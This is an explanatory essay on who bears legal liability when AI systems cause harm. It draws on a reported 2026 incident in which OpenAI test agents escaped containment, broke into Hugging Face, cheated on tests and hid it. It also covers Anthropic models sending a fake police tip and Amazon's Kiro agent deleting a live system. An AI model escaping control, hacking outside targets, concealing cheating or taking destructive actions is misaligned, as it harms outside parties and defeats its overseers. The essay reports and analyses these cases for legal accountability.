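# Legal responsibility and human oversight for AI systems that cannot themselves be held liable

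## Why an AI system cannot be held liable, and who might be instead

When an AI system causes harm, nobody can sue it, fine it or send it to prison. Only a person or an organisation can be held liable, and there is no settled view about which one should be. The usual candidates are the company that built the system, the organisation that deployed it, the individual who used it and the person assigned to oversee it. Some writers think that current law holds none of them liable in certain cases, and a few would give the system itself legal personhood. Much of the argument depends on human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can monitor an AI system and approve, correct or stop what it does.

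A break-in in July 2026 has brought the question of liability into court. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. During the test, a large group of AI agents (AI systems that take actions towards a goal, such as sending messages or running code, without approval for each step) escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the intruders were its own models, which were apparently looking for the test answers. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, points out that no human directed the attack.

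Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion and reconstruct what had happened. It found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California says about 700 agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days. By the end of the month, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked OpenAI for the agents' complete records and $100 million worth of computing. Neither demand was a lawsuit, and OpenAI had not agreed to either at that point, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported.

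Others did sue OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, argued in a complaint of 29 September that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access to other people's computers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, contending that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. He is asking for an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI calls the September suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It says California seems to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified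 (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

Nobody has sued the agents.

### What liability requires

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to bear a penalty. It differs from moral blame, so a company can be liable for an accident that nobody finds shameful. In an ordinary claim for compensation, the injured party has to show that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that courts award money for that kind of harm. The injured party must also show that the defendant is a legal person, meaning a human being or organisation that can hold rights, own assets, owe duties and be sued.

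A motorist who runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's arm meets all of these conditions. Motorists owe a duty of care to other people on the road, running the light breaches that duty, and the arm would not have broken but for the motorist's driving. Lawyers usually start with this "but for" test when deciding causation. If the cyclist had already broken the arm in a fall before the car arrived, the motorist would not be liable for that injury, no matter how badly they drove.

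In the July break-in, damage and causation look fairly easy to show, but breach is harder. A plaintiff would have to prove that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company in its place. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, use OpenAI's own disclosures to list warning signs from 26 May onwards, including an alert on 5 July after which the company took partial measures and then resumed the tests. They regard the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards. California adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. The list of dates is strong evidence that people in the company knew the agents were misbehaving, but weaker evidence that they should have expected a break-in at an outside firm. A court may not have to decide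 whether OpenAI was negligent, because both suits rest mainly on California's law against unfair business practices.

Most crimes also require a guilty state of mind, such as intention or knowledge. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks that what the agents did would probably fall under the main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, if a human had done it. But that statute requires intent, and no person at OpenAI seems to have intended to hack Hugging Face. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the need to prove intent, a standard written with human perpetrators in mind, could limit hacking laws in some of these cases. The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is civil but relies partly on California's computer-access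 statute. It tries to get round the difficulty by alleging that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access either knowingly or in "willful blindness", meaning that they took care not to find out.

### Why the AI system fails at the first step

These questions about duty, breach or intention do not arise for the AI system itself, because it is not a legal person. On 7 July 2026, a few days before the break-in, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, published a statement on how English private law handles AI harm that nobody caused on purpose. The statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, does not bind the courts. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, it starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable, which means that responsibility has to go to somebody else. *AI and the Law*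 (2025), by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, had made the related point that many of the legal problems AI raises come partly from its lack of legal personality.

An AI system's legal status does not depend on how clever it is. A company has no body or mind, but it is a legal person because legislation made it one. Legislators could in principle do the same for AI systems, an option the Law Commission raises but does not propose.

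Even if a judge ordered an AI system to pay, it owns nothing to pay with. An agent may have the use of a company's bank card, but the money belongs to the company, so the company would be paying. Punishment is difficult for the same reason. Fines, prison and professional bans take away money, liberty and livelihood, none of which an AI system has in the eyes of the law. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had taken part, and restricted researchers' access to it. This was a security measure, though it may look a little like a prison sentence, and any loss to research was OpenAI's. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Law Commission accepts that somebody would have to devise a way of sanctioning an AI system before a criminal conviction could mean anything.

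If nobody else is liable either, the victim bears the loss. The Law Commission calls such cases "liability gaps" (quoted by the news site Legal Cheek, 2025). Whether they occur, and how often, is disputed.

### Four kinds of liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper who leaves spilt oil on the floor all morning must pay damages to a customer who slips on it and is hurt.

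Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. In many places a demolition firm whose explosives crack a neighbour's wall has to pay for the wall even if it followed every precaution.

Product liability is a manufacturer's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product, for example when a kettle with faulty wiring burns the person who bought it. In many legal systems it is a form of strict liability, because the buyer has to prove the defect but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

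Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, pay for a wrong that someone else committed while acting for it. For example, a parcel company pays when its driver runs into a parked car while making deliveries. The rule does not fit AI agents neatly, although they also work on a company's behalf and people often make the comparison. The employer's liability depends on the employee having committed a wrong, and something that is not a legal person cannot commit one. To hold a company liable for harm caused by its AI agent, a court would have to extend the rule or find that the company itself was at fault.

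Whether strict liability or negligence applies can decide a case, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes the choice between them as a core dispute over AI agents. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. A claimant would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the standards for careful practice are not fully settled. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

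### What liability is for

Lawyers usually give three reasons for liability. It compensates victims by moving the cost of their injuries to someone else. It deters harm because people who expect to pay for it have a reason to prevent it. It also holds wrongdoers to account, because a court publicly finds that they did wrong and must answer for it.

In a simple traffic accident, all three aims lead to the same defendant. The careless motorist pays through an insurer, drives more carefully afterwards and hears from a judge whose fault it was. The aims can lead to different defendants when a courier hits a pedestrian while reading the next address off a phone, on a delivery schedule that nobody could keep without reading while driving. The courier is the wrongdoer, or at least the most visible one, but is likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award. A pedestrian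 who needs years of care will therefore want to sue the delivery firm. The firm is also the better target for preventing future accidents, because it can change the schedule for every courier at once.

The people pressing OpenAI over the July break-in want different things. Delangue's demand for computing comes closest to compensation. California seeks fines, which are meant to deter and would not go to Hugging Face. Tyler Whitmer, who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, hopes for an injunction that would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. Nguyen and colleagues care most about accountability, and they object to the phrase "rogue agents" because it draws attention away from the managers who set the goals and loosened the rules. In this case, all of these demands fall on OpenAI, which built the models, ran the test and has money.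 If a small firm with few assets had rented the same models and lost control of them, a victim seeking compensation would still have pursued OpenAI, while someone looking for the wrongdoer might have pursued only the small firm.

### The chain from developer to overseer

Several parties are usually involved between the making of an AI system and the harm. The developer, called the provider in EU law, is the company that builds the model or system. The deployer is the organisation, such as a bank, hospital or city government, that uses the system in its own activities. The user is the individual who gives the system a task or acts on its output. The overseer is the person assigned to monitor the system and to approve, correct or stop what it does. One party can hold several of these roles. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was both developer and deployer.

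More often they are separate. The Law Commission explains that a small number of organisations develop the largest models, and other companies then train those models further and build them into products, which makes it unclear who is "responsible" for an output. A cloud provider may host the result. Axios mentions an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class; the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class. The Australian had not asked the agent to hack anything, the developer presumably did not know about the gym, and the customer who lost the place had no contract with either of them.

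Harm caused by an AI system can be hard to trace to a human decision. In 2024, New York City launched a chatbot to advise people on running a business, and it told some that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Farrar (2026) notes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that nobody at City Hall had written an instruction to say this. Tracing responsibility is harder with agents. Jordi Weinstock, an adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Farrar that an agent may split one task across thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who decided what.

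Proposals for new law tend to assign responsibility to particular parties. According to Roll Call, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, announced plans in September 2026 for a bill that would make AI companies liable for designing systems recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. The division between the two is less clear when a company supplies a system with a known weakness to an organisation that uses it in a hurry.

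### The clinic case

An invented case makes the views easier to compare. A clinic uses an AI system, bought from a software company, to sort referrals (requests from other doctors to see a patient) into urgent and routine. A nurse must approve each decision before it takes effect. The nurse has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift, which allows 72 seconds each without breaks. The system marks an urgent referral as routine, the nurse approves the decision, and the patient waits too long for treatment. The resulting harm costs €1,000,000.

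The software company is the developer and the clinic is the deployer. The nurse is the overseer and also a user, since the nurse acts on the system's output. Weinstock and two colleagues at Harvard discuss a similar case, in which AI helps to rank patients in an emergency room. They class it as a high-risk system under human control, for which hospitals and manufacturers can be liable when something goes wrong.

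Causation does not identify a single defendant. The patient might have been treated in time if the system had sorted the referral correctly, if the nurse had rejected its decision, or if the clinic had allowed ten minutes per referral, which would have reduced the shift to 48 referrals. The case is designed to leave open whether a software defect caused the error and whether the clinic knew how often the system makes mistakes. It is also not obvious that a careful nurse would have noticed this mistake in 72 seconds.

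### Why people want a human in the loop

The clinic could have let the system sort referrals by itself. One reason to involve a nurse is the hope that the nurse will catch mistakes. Another is that someone can be held responsible if a patient is harmed. Whitmer wants legal mechanisms that tie the harm an agent causes "back to a responsible human" or to a company, and many people who don't follow AI lawsuits would probably say something similar about a hospital. Unlike the system, the nurse is a legal person, owes the patient a duty of care, can explain the decision to a court, and has a job and a professional licence to lose.

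The law firm A&O Shearman expects disputes about AI to depend largely on evidence and causation, and it counts human oversight and good records among the practical safeguards. An approval with a name and time on it is one such record. It may help the clinic show that it took care, but it may equally help the patient's lawyer show that the nurse did not. However, a nurse is unlikely to be able to pay €1,000,000, and a signature doesn't show that the nurse had time to check the decision.

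## The view that autonomous systems leave harms for which nobody is responsible

Suppose the software company tested its system properly, the clinic had good reasons for buying it, and the nurse checked each referral as well as anyone can in 72 seconds. The patient still waits too long and suffers harm. Some philosophers think that nobody is responsible in a case like this, and that machines that learn will make such cases common. They call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should answer, though nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

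### Matthias on learning machines

Much of the debate goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the condition, which most people accept in everyday life, that someone is responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives based on them. An ordinary machine's instruction manual describes what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. People who burn their house down with a candle are responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode and the user had no control over it.

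The makers of a learning machine may not know what it has learned. In an older kind of program, a programmer writes each rule and can look it up later. A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numerical weights. Nobody can tell from these weights what information the network contains or, more importantly for Matthias, what is missing, so its makers can only find out by testing it.

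Manufacturers and operators can also lack control. Some machines keep learning by trial and error after they are sold, so mistakes are part of how they work, and both their designers and their surroundings shape their behaviour. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. The operator of such a machine often lacks control too, because the machine may have more information than the operator or work too fast for anyone to step in.

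Matthias concludes that nobody is responsible. He thinks it would be unjust to blame people for something they could not control, and he doesn't suggest that the machine itself could be held responsible. He also doesn't expect people to stop using the machines, since simpler programs cannot do the same work.

His closest example to the clinic is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, for use in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm as long as people know the program's limits beforehand. He adds that having an expert confirm every diagnosis would not solve the problem, because a place with an expert available would not need the program. The clinic does have a nurse review each referral, but only for 72 seconds. More importantly,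 the clinic's system made the dangerous kind of mistake, a missed case rather than a false alarm. If the software company could have set the system to mark doubtful referrals as urgent, it had control over which kind of mistake was more likely, even if it could not have predicted what would happen to this patient.

A lot therefore depends on how precisely someone must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Matthias says that a statistic about how often lifts work well is no guarantee against errors, and so is no use for settling responsibility. Courts are usually less demanding in negligence cases, asking whether the defendant should have expected harm of that general kind, and a company that knows its system's error rate expects it to missort some urgent referrals. The argument that nobody is responsible works better for AI agents, because an agent with internet access can do things that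 nobody thought to test for, whereas a system that sorts referrals into two piles can go wrong in only two ways.

### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

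Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are responsible. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home.

The officer who sent the aircraft seems a better candidate for responsibility, and is the one armies prefer. An officer who orders artillery fire is held responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but he thinks it becomes unfair to blame the officer once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what the weapon does.

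The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. An army could destroy it, but Sparrow doubts that this would be a punishment, since punishment has to make someone suffer. It would also have to be suffering that we would regret if the machine turned out to be innocent. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

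Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. He thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem only until combat became too fast for people. Even under that requirement, a pilot may approve a target because an AI system has classified a dot on the radar as hostile, and it is unclear who is responsible for the classification. The nurse depends on the clinic's system in a similar way.

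Sparrow himself says that the weapons that existed in 2007 were still comparable to artillery. He does not say exactly how autonomous a machine must be before the officer stops being responsible, and he calls the boundary fuzzy. This makes his argument hard to apply to any particular system, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### Danaher on the wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher separates compensating for a harm from deserving punishment for it, a distinction Matthias does not make. Danaher thinks compensation is the easier problem. He accepts that negligence claims may fail when a machine does something its manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen. But strict liability, vicarious liability or a public fund could still compensate the victim.

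Punishment is more difficult because it requires someone who deserves it. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Other studies suggest that people base punishment more on how blameworthy the offender was than on what would deter others. As robots do more, Danaher expects them to cause more of the kind of harm that makes people look for someone to blame. He doubts that robots have the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers may not have intended the harm or knowingly risked it, and any remaining blame will be divided among a large team, with little falling on each member. He calls the result a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but cannot find anyone who deserves it.

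Danaher admits that this need not trouble people who only want wrongdoers to get what they deserve, since no wrongdoer has escaped. He is more concerned about scapegoats. People may also blame the robot. In one experiment, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous. A company could exploit this by making its robots look like suitable culprits.

Danaher has since become less pessimistic about responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he suggests that some of them are welcome, because handing a terrible choice to a machine can relieve people of the burden of making it. Deciding which of two equally ill patients to treat first might be such a choice. The argument does not cover mistakes, such as marking an urgent referral as routine.

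### Moral gaps and legal gaps

Someone can be legally liable for a harm even when nobody is morally responsible for it. Under strict liability, for example, a company may have to pay for an accident that was nobody's fault. Conversely, a reckless company may escape liability because its victim can't prove what went wrong.

Not every uncompensated injury is a gap either. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) gives the example of someone struck by lightning, where nobody is liable and most people would find that acceptable. It contrasts this with a self-learning drone that avoids a passenger aircraft by crashing onto a person below. The operator could not influence the manoeuvre, and the drone did what its manufacturer designed it to do. Still, someone chose to fly it, so it seems wrong to leave the injured person without compensation. The paper holds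 that a liability gap exists when legal liability does not match moral responsibility. It distinguishes four types, and the clinic could face any of them.

- **Nobody is liable.** A court finds no defect in the software and no carelessness at the clinic. This is the gap that Matthias had in mind.
- **The wrong person is liable.** The court blames the nurse, whose name is on the approval, although the clinic set the pace. The clinic would normally have to pay as the nurse's employer, so the patient may get the money while the nurse loses a licence.
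- **Several parties blame each other.** The software company complains that 72 seconds was too short for a proper check. The clinic replies that the company exaggerated the system's accuracy. The patient has to argue with both and may run out of money before either of them pays.
- **Legal regimes compete.** The software company is based abroad and has followed all the rules there. It also maintains that it sold a service, to which product liability does not apply. The patient's lawyers have to settle which country's law governs the claim before they can discuss the referral.

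If Matthias is right about the clinic, the software company, the clinic and the nurse pay nothing, and the patient bears the €1,000,000 loss. The public may cover some of it, since Matthias notes that societies use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. In the other situations on the list, somebody may well be responsible, and the patient's difficulty is proving it or suing the right party. Better access to the system's records would help with that, but it would not help a patient whose injury was nobody's fault.

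### Crimes that require intent

The claim that nobody is responsible is easiest to defend in criminal law. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build. The following month Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) relays both remarks from a Bloomberg report and mentions that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A person who knowingly does this commits a crime in many places. If nobody at Anthropic asked for the tip or knew about it, a prosecutor would struggle to find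 anyone with the required state of mind.

The July break-in raises the same difficulty under the main American anti-hacking statute. Prosecutors have a few ways round it.

Recklessness means going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. Many offences, including some forms of homicide, require no more than that. A manager who watches agents escape from one test and starts the next without fixing anything might be guilty of such an offence if somebody died as a result. Recklessness does not help much with hacking, because the American statute's offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who accessed the computer intentionally. Danaher considers whether making any highly autonomous machine could count as reckless, but rejects the idea as unfair because nobody treats the makers of other useful devices this way.

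Prosecutors could also charge the company. The US Supreme Court upheld corporate criminal liability in 1909 (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*). Courts may attribute an employee's crime to the company, or treat the intentions of its senior officers as its own. Either way, a human must have had the guilty state of mind. Courts can sometimes add together what different employees knew, as an American appeals court did in 1987 when it upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. But even if ten employees each knew that the agents were unreliable, that would not show that the company intended to hack Hugging Face.

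The innocent-agent doctrine covers people who commit crimes through somebody else. A thief who sends a small child into a shop to take a watch is guilty of theft, as if the thief had taken it, because the child does not understand what is happening. The same reasoning applies to a criminal who tells an AI agent to empty a bank account, because only the criminal has a guilty mind. The doctrine therefore prevents what is probably the most common danger, that people will escape liability by acting through AI agents. It does not apply when an AI agent acts without being asked, because nobody is using the agent to commit a crime.

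Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts look at how the AI system worked for evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight and its safety features for the standard of care. This could expose a developer who built an agent to get results by any means and then claimed to be surprised by what it did. The approach is a less convincing substitute for intent when all the evidence suggests that no human wanted the outcome. A court that convicted someone in that situation would in effect be redefining the crime.

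Weil's warning therefore holds for crimes of intent when no human intended the act and no lesser offence applies. It is too broad if he also meant it to cover compensation, because a victim can win a negligence claim without proving that anyone intended harm.

### Is the gap real, and does it matter?

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects Matthias's conclusion altogether. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, an episode of Danaher's podcast Philosophical Disquisitions featuring Tigard, separates three sides of responsibility: attributing an act to someone, holding them accountable and expecting them to answer for it. For example, the clinic's director could explain to the patient why the nurse had 72 seconds per referral, even if the director does not deserve blame for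 the mistake. Many patients would want that explanation, but it would not pay for their care. Criminal courts also cannot be so flexible, because they have to apply offences as the law defined them beforehand.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks exactly when these gaps are supposed to occur. He describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without making any effort to anticipate the risks. She cannot predict or control what it does, but she is clearly to blame when it injures bystanders. So is someone who knowingly takes a high risk or wants to cause harm. Anyone who believes in responsibility gaps therefore has to find conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless because the machine is autonomous. Königs thinks nobody has yet specified such a case, though he does not rule one out.

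It would be careless to sell an ordinary lift without knowing how it will behave, but the maker of a learning lift like Matthias's cannot know this in detail. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that this doesn't excuse the maker, because people chose how to train the system, what to let it do and where to use it. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to repair a defect in a cloud service but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, leaving customers in mainland China without the service for 13 hours. Amazon called this user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that this blames the engineer for something the engineer could not have interrupted. Amazon and Medsker and Virmani all trace the failure to a human decision about what the agent could do, and disagree mainly about whose decision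 it was.

A company that chooses to run an unpredictable system is responsible for that choice, then, which removes many of the supposed gaps but not all of them, because the choice may have been a good one. If the clinic's system misses fewer urgent referrals than nurses working alone, the clinic did nothing wrong by buying it, but some patients will still come to harm. Matthias would say that nobody is responsible for those injuries. Königs could agree, and add that ordinary machines also cause accidents for which nobody is to blame.

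Königs thinks responsibility gaps need not worry us much. The two main fears are that they would encourage harmful behaviour and that they would make certain wars unjust, and he considers both exaggerated. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap which bothers nobody is a contradiction in terms, like a calamity that nobody minds. Königs had anticipated this objection, and writes that if a gap is a problem by definition, then his claim is that there are no responsibility gaps. This part of the disagreement is largely about how to define the term, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the whole concept defective.

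### What remains in civil and criminal law

For civil law, Matthias's argument shows at most that victims who have to prove fault will sometimes lose, either because everyone took reasonable care or because the evidence is too hard to obtain. Victims can also lose claims that depend on what the defendant knew. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system sends out smaller agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user may not have infringed anyone's copyright directly, and such a general request does not show that the user knew what the agents would do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps in December 2026, especially for the developers of models. Compensation is still possible, because legislators can drop the requirement of fault, as they have for many other products. Compensation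 would then not depend on whether Matthias is right about blame.

Lawmakers have less freedom in criminal law. They could make it an offence to run dangerous agents without proper safeguards, and prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy takes a similar approach and would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. But a developer convicted of having poor safeguards would not be guilty of hacking, and the victims of a break-in might feel, as Danaher predicts, that nobody had been punished for it.

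## The view that existing law already reaches the people behind the system

Many lawyers think ordinary civil law can make somebody pay for most of the harm AI agents cause, though they accept that the agents are awkward for criminal law. Courts have applied old principles to new machines before. In 1916 New York's highest court allowed Donald MacPherson to sue Buick after a wooden wheel on his car collapsed. MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick, but the court held that a carmaker owes a duty of care to anyone likely to use the car. In 1972 an American appeals court heard a case in which a computer at the insurer State Farm had revived a customer's lapsed policy and backdated it to before a fatal accident. State Farm blamed a computer error, but the court held the company to the policy, reasoning that a computer does only what people have told it to do.

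That reasoning does not fit a neural network, because its developers never wrote out what it would do. But the same conclusion can be reached without it, because companies are already liable for many things they did not dictate. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, points out that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and he wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He asks why anyone would otherwise hire writers, lawyers or doctors, when an AI system is cheaper and would also free the employer from liability. This argument is more about incentives than about current law, but judges often consider both when they face a new question.

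### Ohm and the Trump administration

Paul Ohm defended this view at the Senate hearing of 30 September 2026. According to Roll Call, he called the common law, the body of law that judges build up case by case, "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. He said existing routes to accountability include state tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, and the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several lawsuits against AI providers, told Axios that consumer-protection and product-liability law can address much of the problem while governments debate new rules.

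Ohm, however, does not think existing law is enough. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he expects "a lot of confusing case law" and would prefer a clear statute. He urged the senators to consider strict liability where an AI agent injures or kills someone, or damages critical infrastructure. Victims of these harms would then not have to prove carelessness, while negligence would presumably remain the usual rule for other harms. He also suggested changing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that consumers could sue developers and deployers over a cyberattack by an AI agent, according to *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse).

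The Trump administration has more confidence in current law. According to Stanciuc, both Bessent, the treasury secretary, and David Sacks, who used to be the White House's AI czar, would rather rely on the liability laws already in force than write new rules. In September, Bessent said the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies and called the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" (both quoted in Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He added that the labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

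Bessent told Congress that creators should be liable for what they build, and Senator Hawley suggested treating "if you break it, you pay for it" as standard American doctrine. Both were describing strict liability rather than negligence, so they went further than the law they were defending.

Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should be liable for the damage they cause, but objects to people who use this as an argument against regulation. He cites the investor Mark Cuban, who asked whom we trust to work out how current laws apply to AI. Marcus's claim that liability is pointless without the right regulation is too strong, because several people have already won money from companies over automated systems under general law. But he is right that liability does not replace regulation, since a regulator can demand tests before a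 release, while a lawsuit usually starts after somebody has been hurt.

### Negligence, step by step

The first step is to show a duty of care, which is rarely in doubt when an AI system causes physical injury. A clinic owes this duty to its patients, and manufacturers have owed it to users since the Buick case. Duty is harder to establish for financial loss. Courts don't want everyone who loses money to be able to sue everyone whose carelessness played some part, so they usually look for a closer relationship, like the one between an airline and its customer. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test. If much of its loss turned out to be the cost of investigating, OpenAI could dispute both that it owed a duty to prevent that kind of loss and that it was careless.

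Next, the claimant has to show a lack of reasonable care. The court judges the conduct of the people and companies involved, so a mistake by the AI system does not prove negligence by itself. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

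*B* < *P* × *L*.

Some invented figures show how this applies to the clinic. Spending ten minutes per referral instead of 72 seconds would take 8.8 more minutes of a nurse's time, which costs about €5.90 at €40 an hour. If the slower check prevented one loss of €1,000,000 in every 100,000 referrals, it would save an average of €10 per referral, and the clinic would be negligent to omit it. If it prevented one such loss in every 200,000, it would save €5 per referral, and the clinic would not be negligent to omit it. The clinic can't calculate this without knowing how often its system marks urgent referrals as routine and how many of those mistakes a slower check would catch. A court might well regard failing to find out as careless in itself. Few judges put numbers into the formula, and many legal systems don't use it, but most courts weigh the same factors in some form.

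A company may also point out that it followed industry practice, which is useful evidence but not decisive. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. OpenAI's reply to California, that every major lab has identified the same problem, might therefore be of limited help in a negligence case.

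In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to outsiders. The remaining risk is a problem because a victim cannot win a negligence claim against a developer who took reasonable care.

The harm must also have been foreseeable. In a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The boy won because burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps where children could play with them, even though nobody would have predicted the explosion. By the same reasoning, an AI company can be liable even if it did not foresee exactly how its system would cause harm.

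Much then depends on how the lawyers describe what happened. Chris Painter, who runs the AI testing organisation METR, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it, Liu reports. Few people would have predicted all that, but the danger is more naturally described as agents hacking the wrong target, which a company that tests how well its agents can hack ought to consider. The hiding helps both sides' arguments, because it made the agents harder to catch but gave OpenAI days in which to catch them.

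Each incident makes the next one more foreseeable. According to Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, Anthropic reported shortly after OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A lab that runs a similar test now could hardly call a break-in unimaginable. AI companies have also written a great deal about the dangers of their own products. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect litigants to draw on this historic paper trail.

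Finally, an event between the defendant's carelessness and the injury can break the chain of causation, and a free and deliberate act by another person sometimes does. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so its unexpected decisions seem closer to the behavior of animals in older cases. In 1935 the English Court of Appeal considered a case in which a driver had left a two-horse van unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a policeman was hurt while stopping them. The court held the van's owners liable and found the chain unbroken, because horses left alone in a crowded street are likely to bolt and boys are likely to provoke them. An agent with hacking skills and weak containment seems similar to those horses, though a court might prefer a different comparison.

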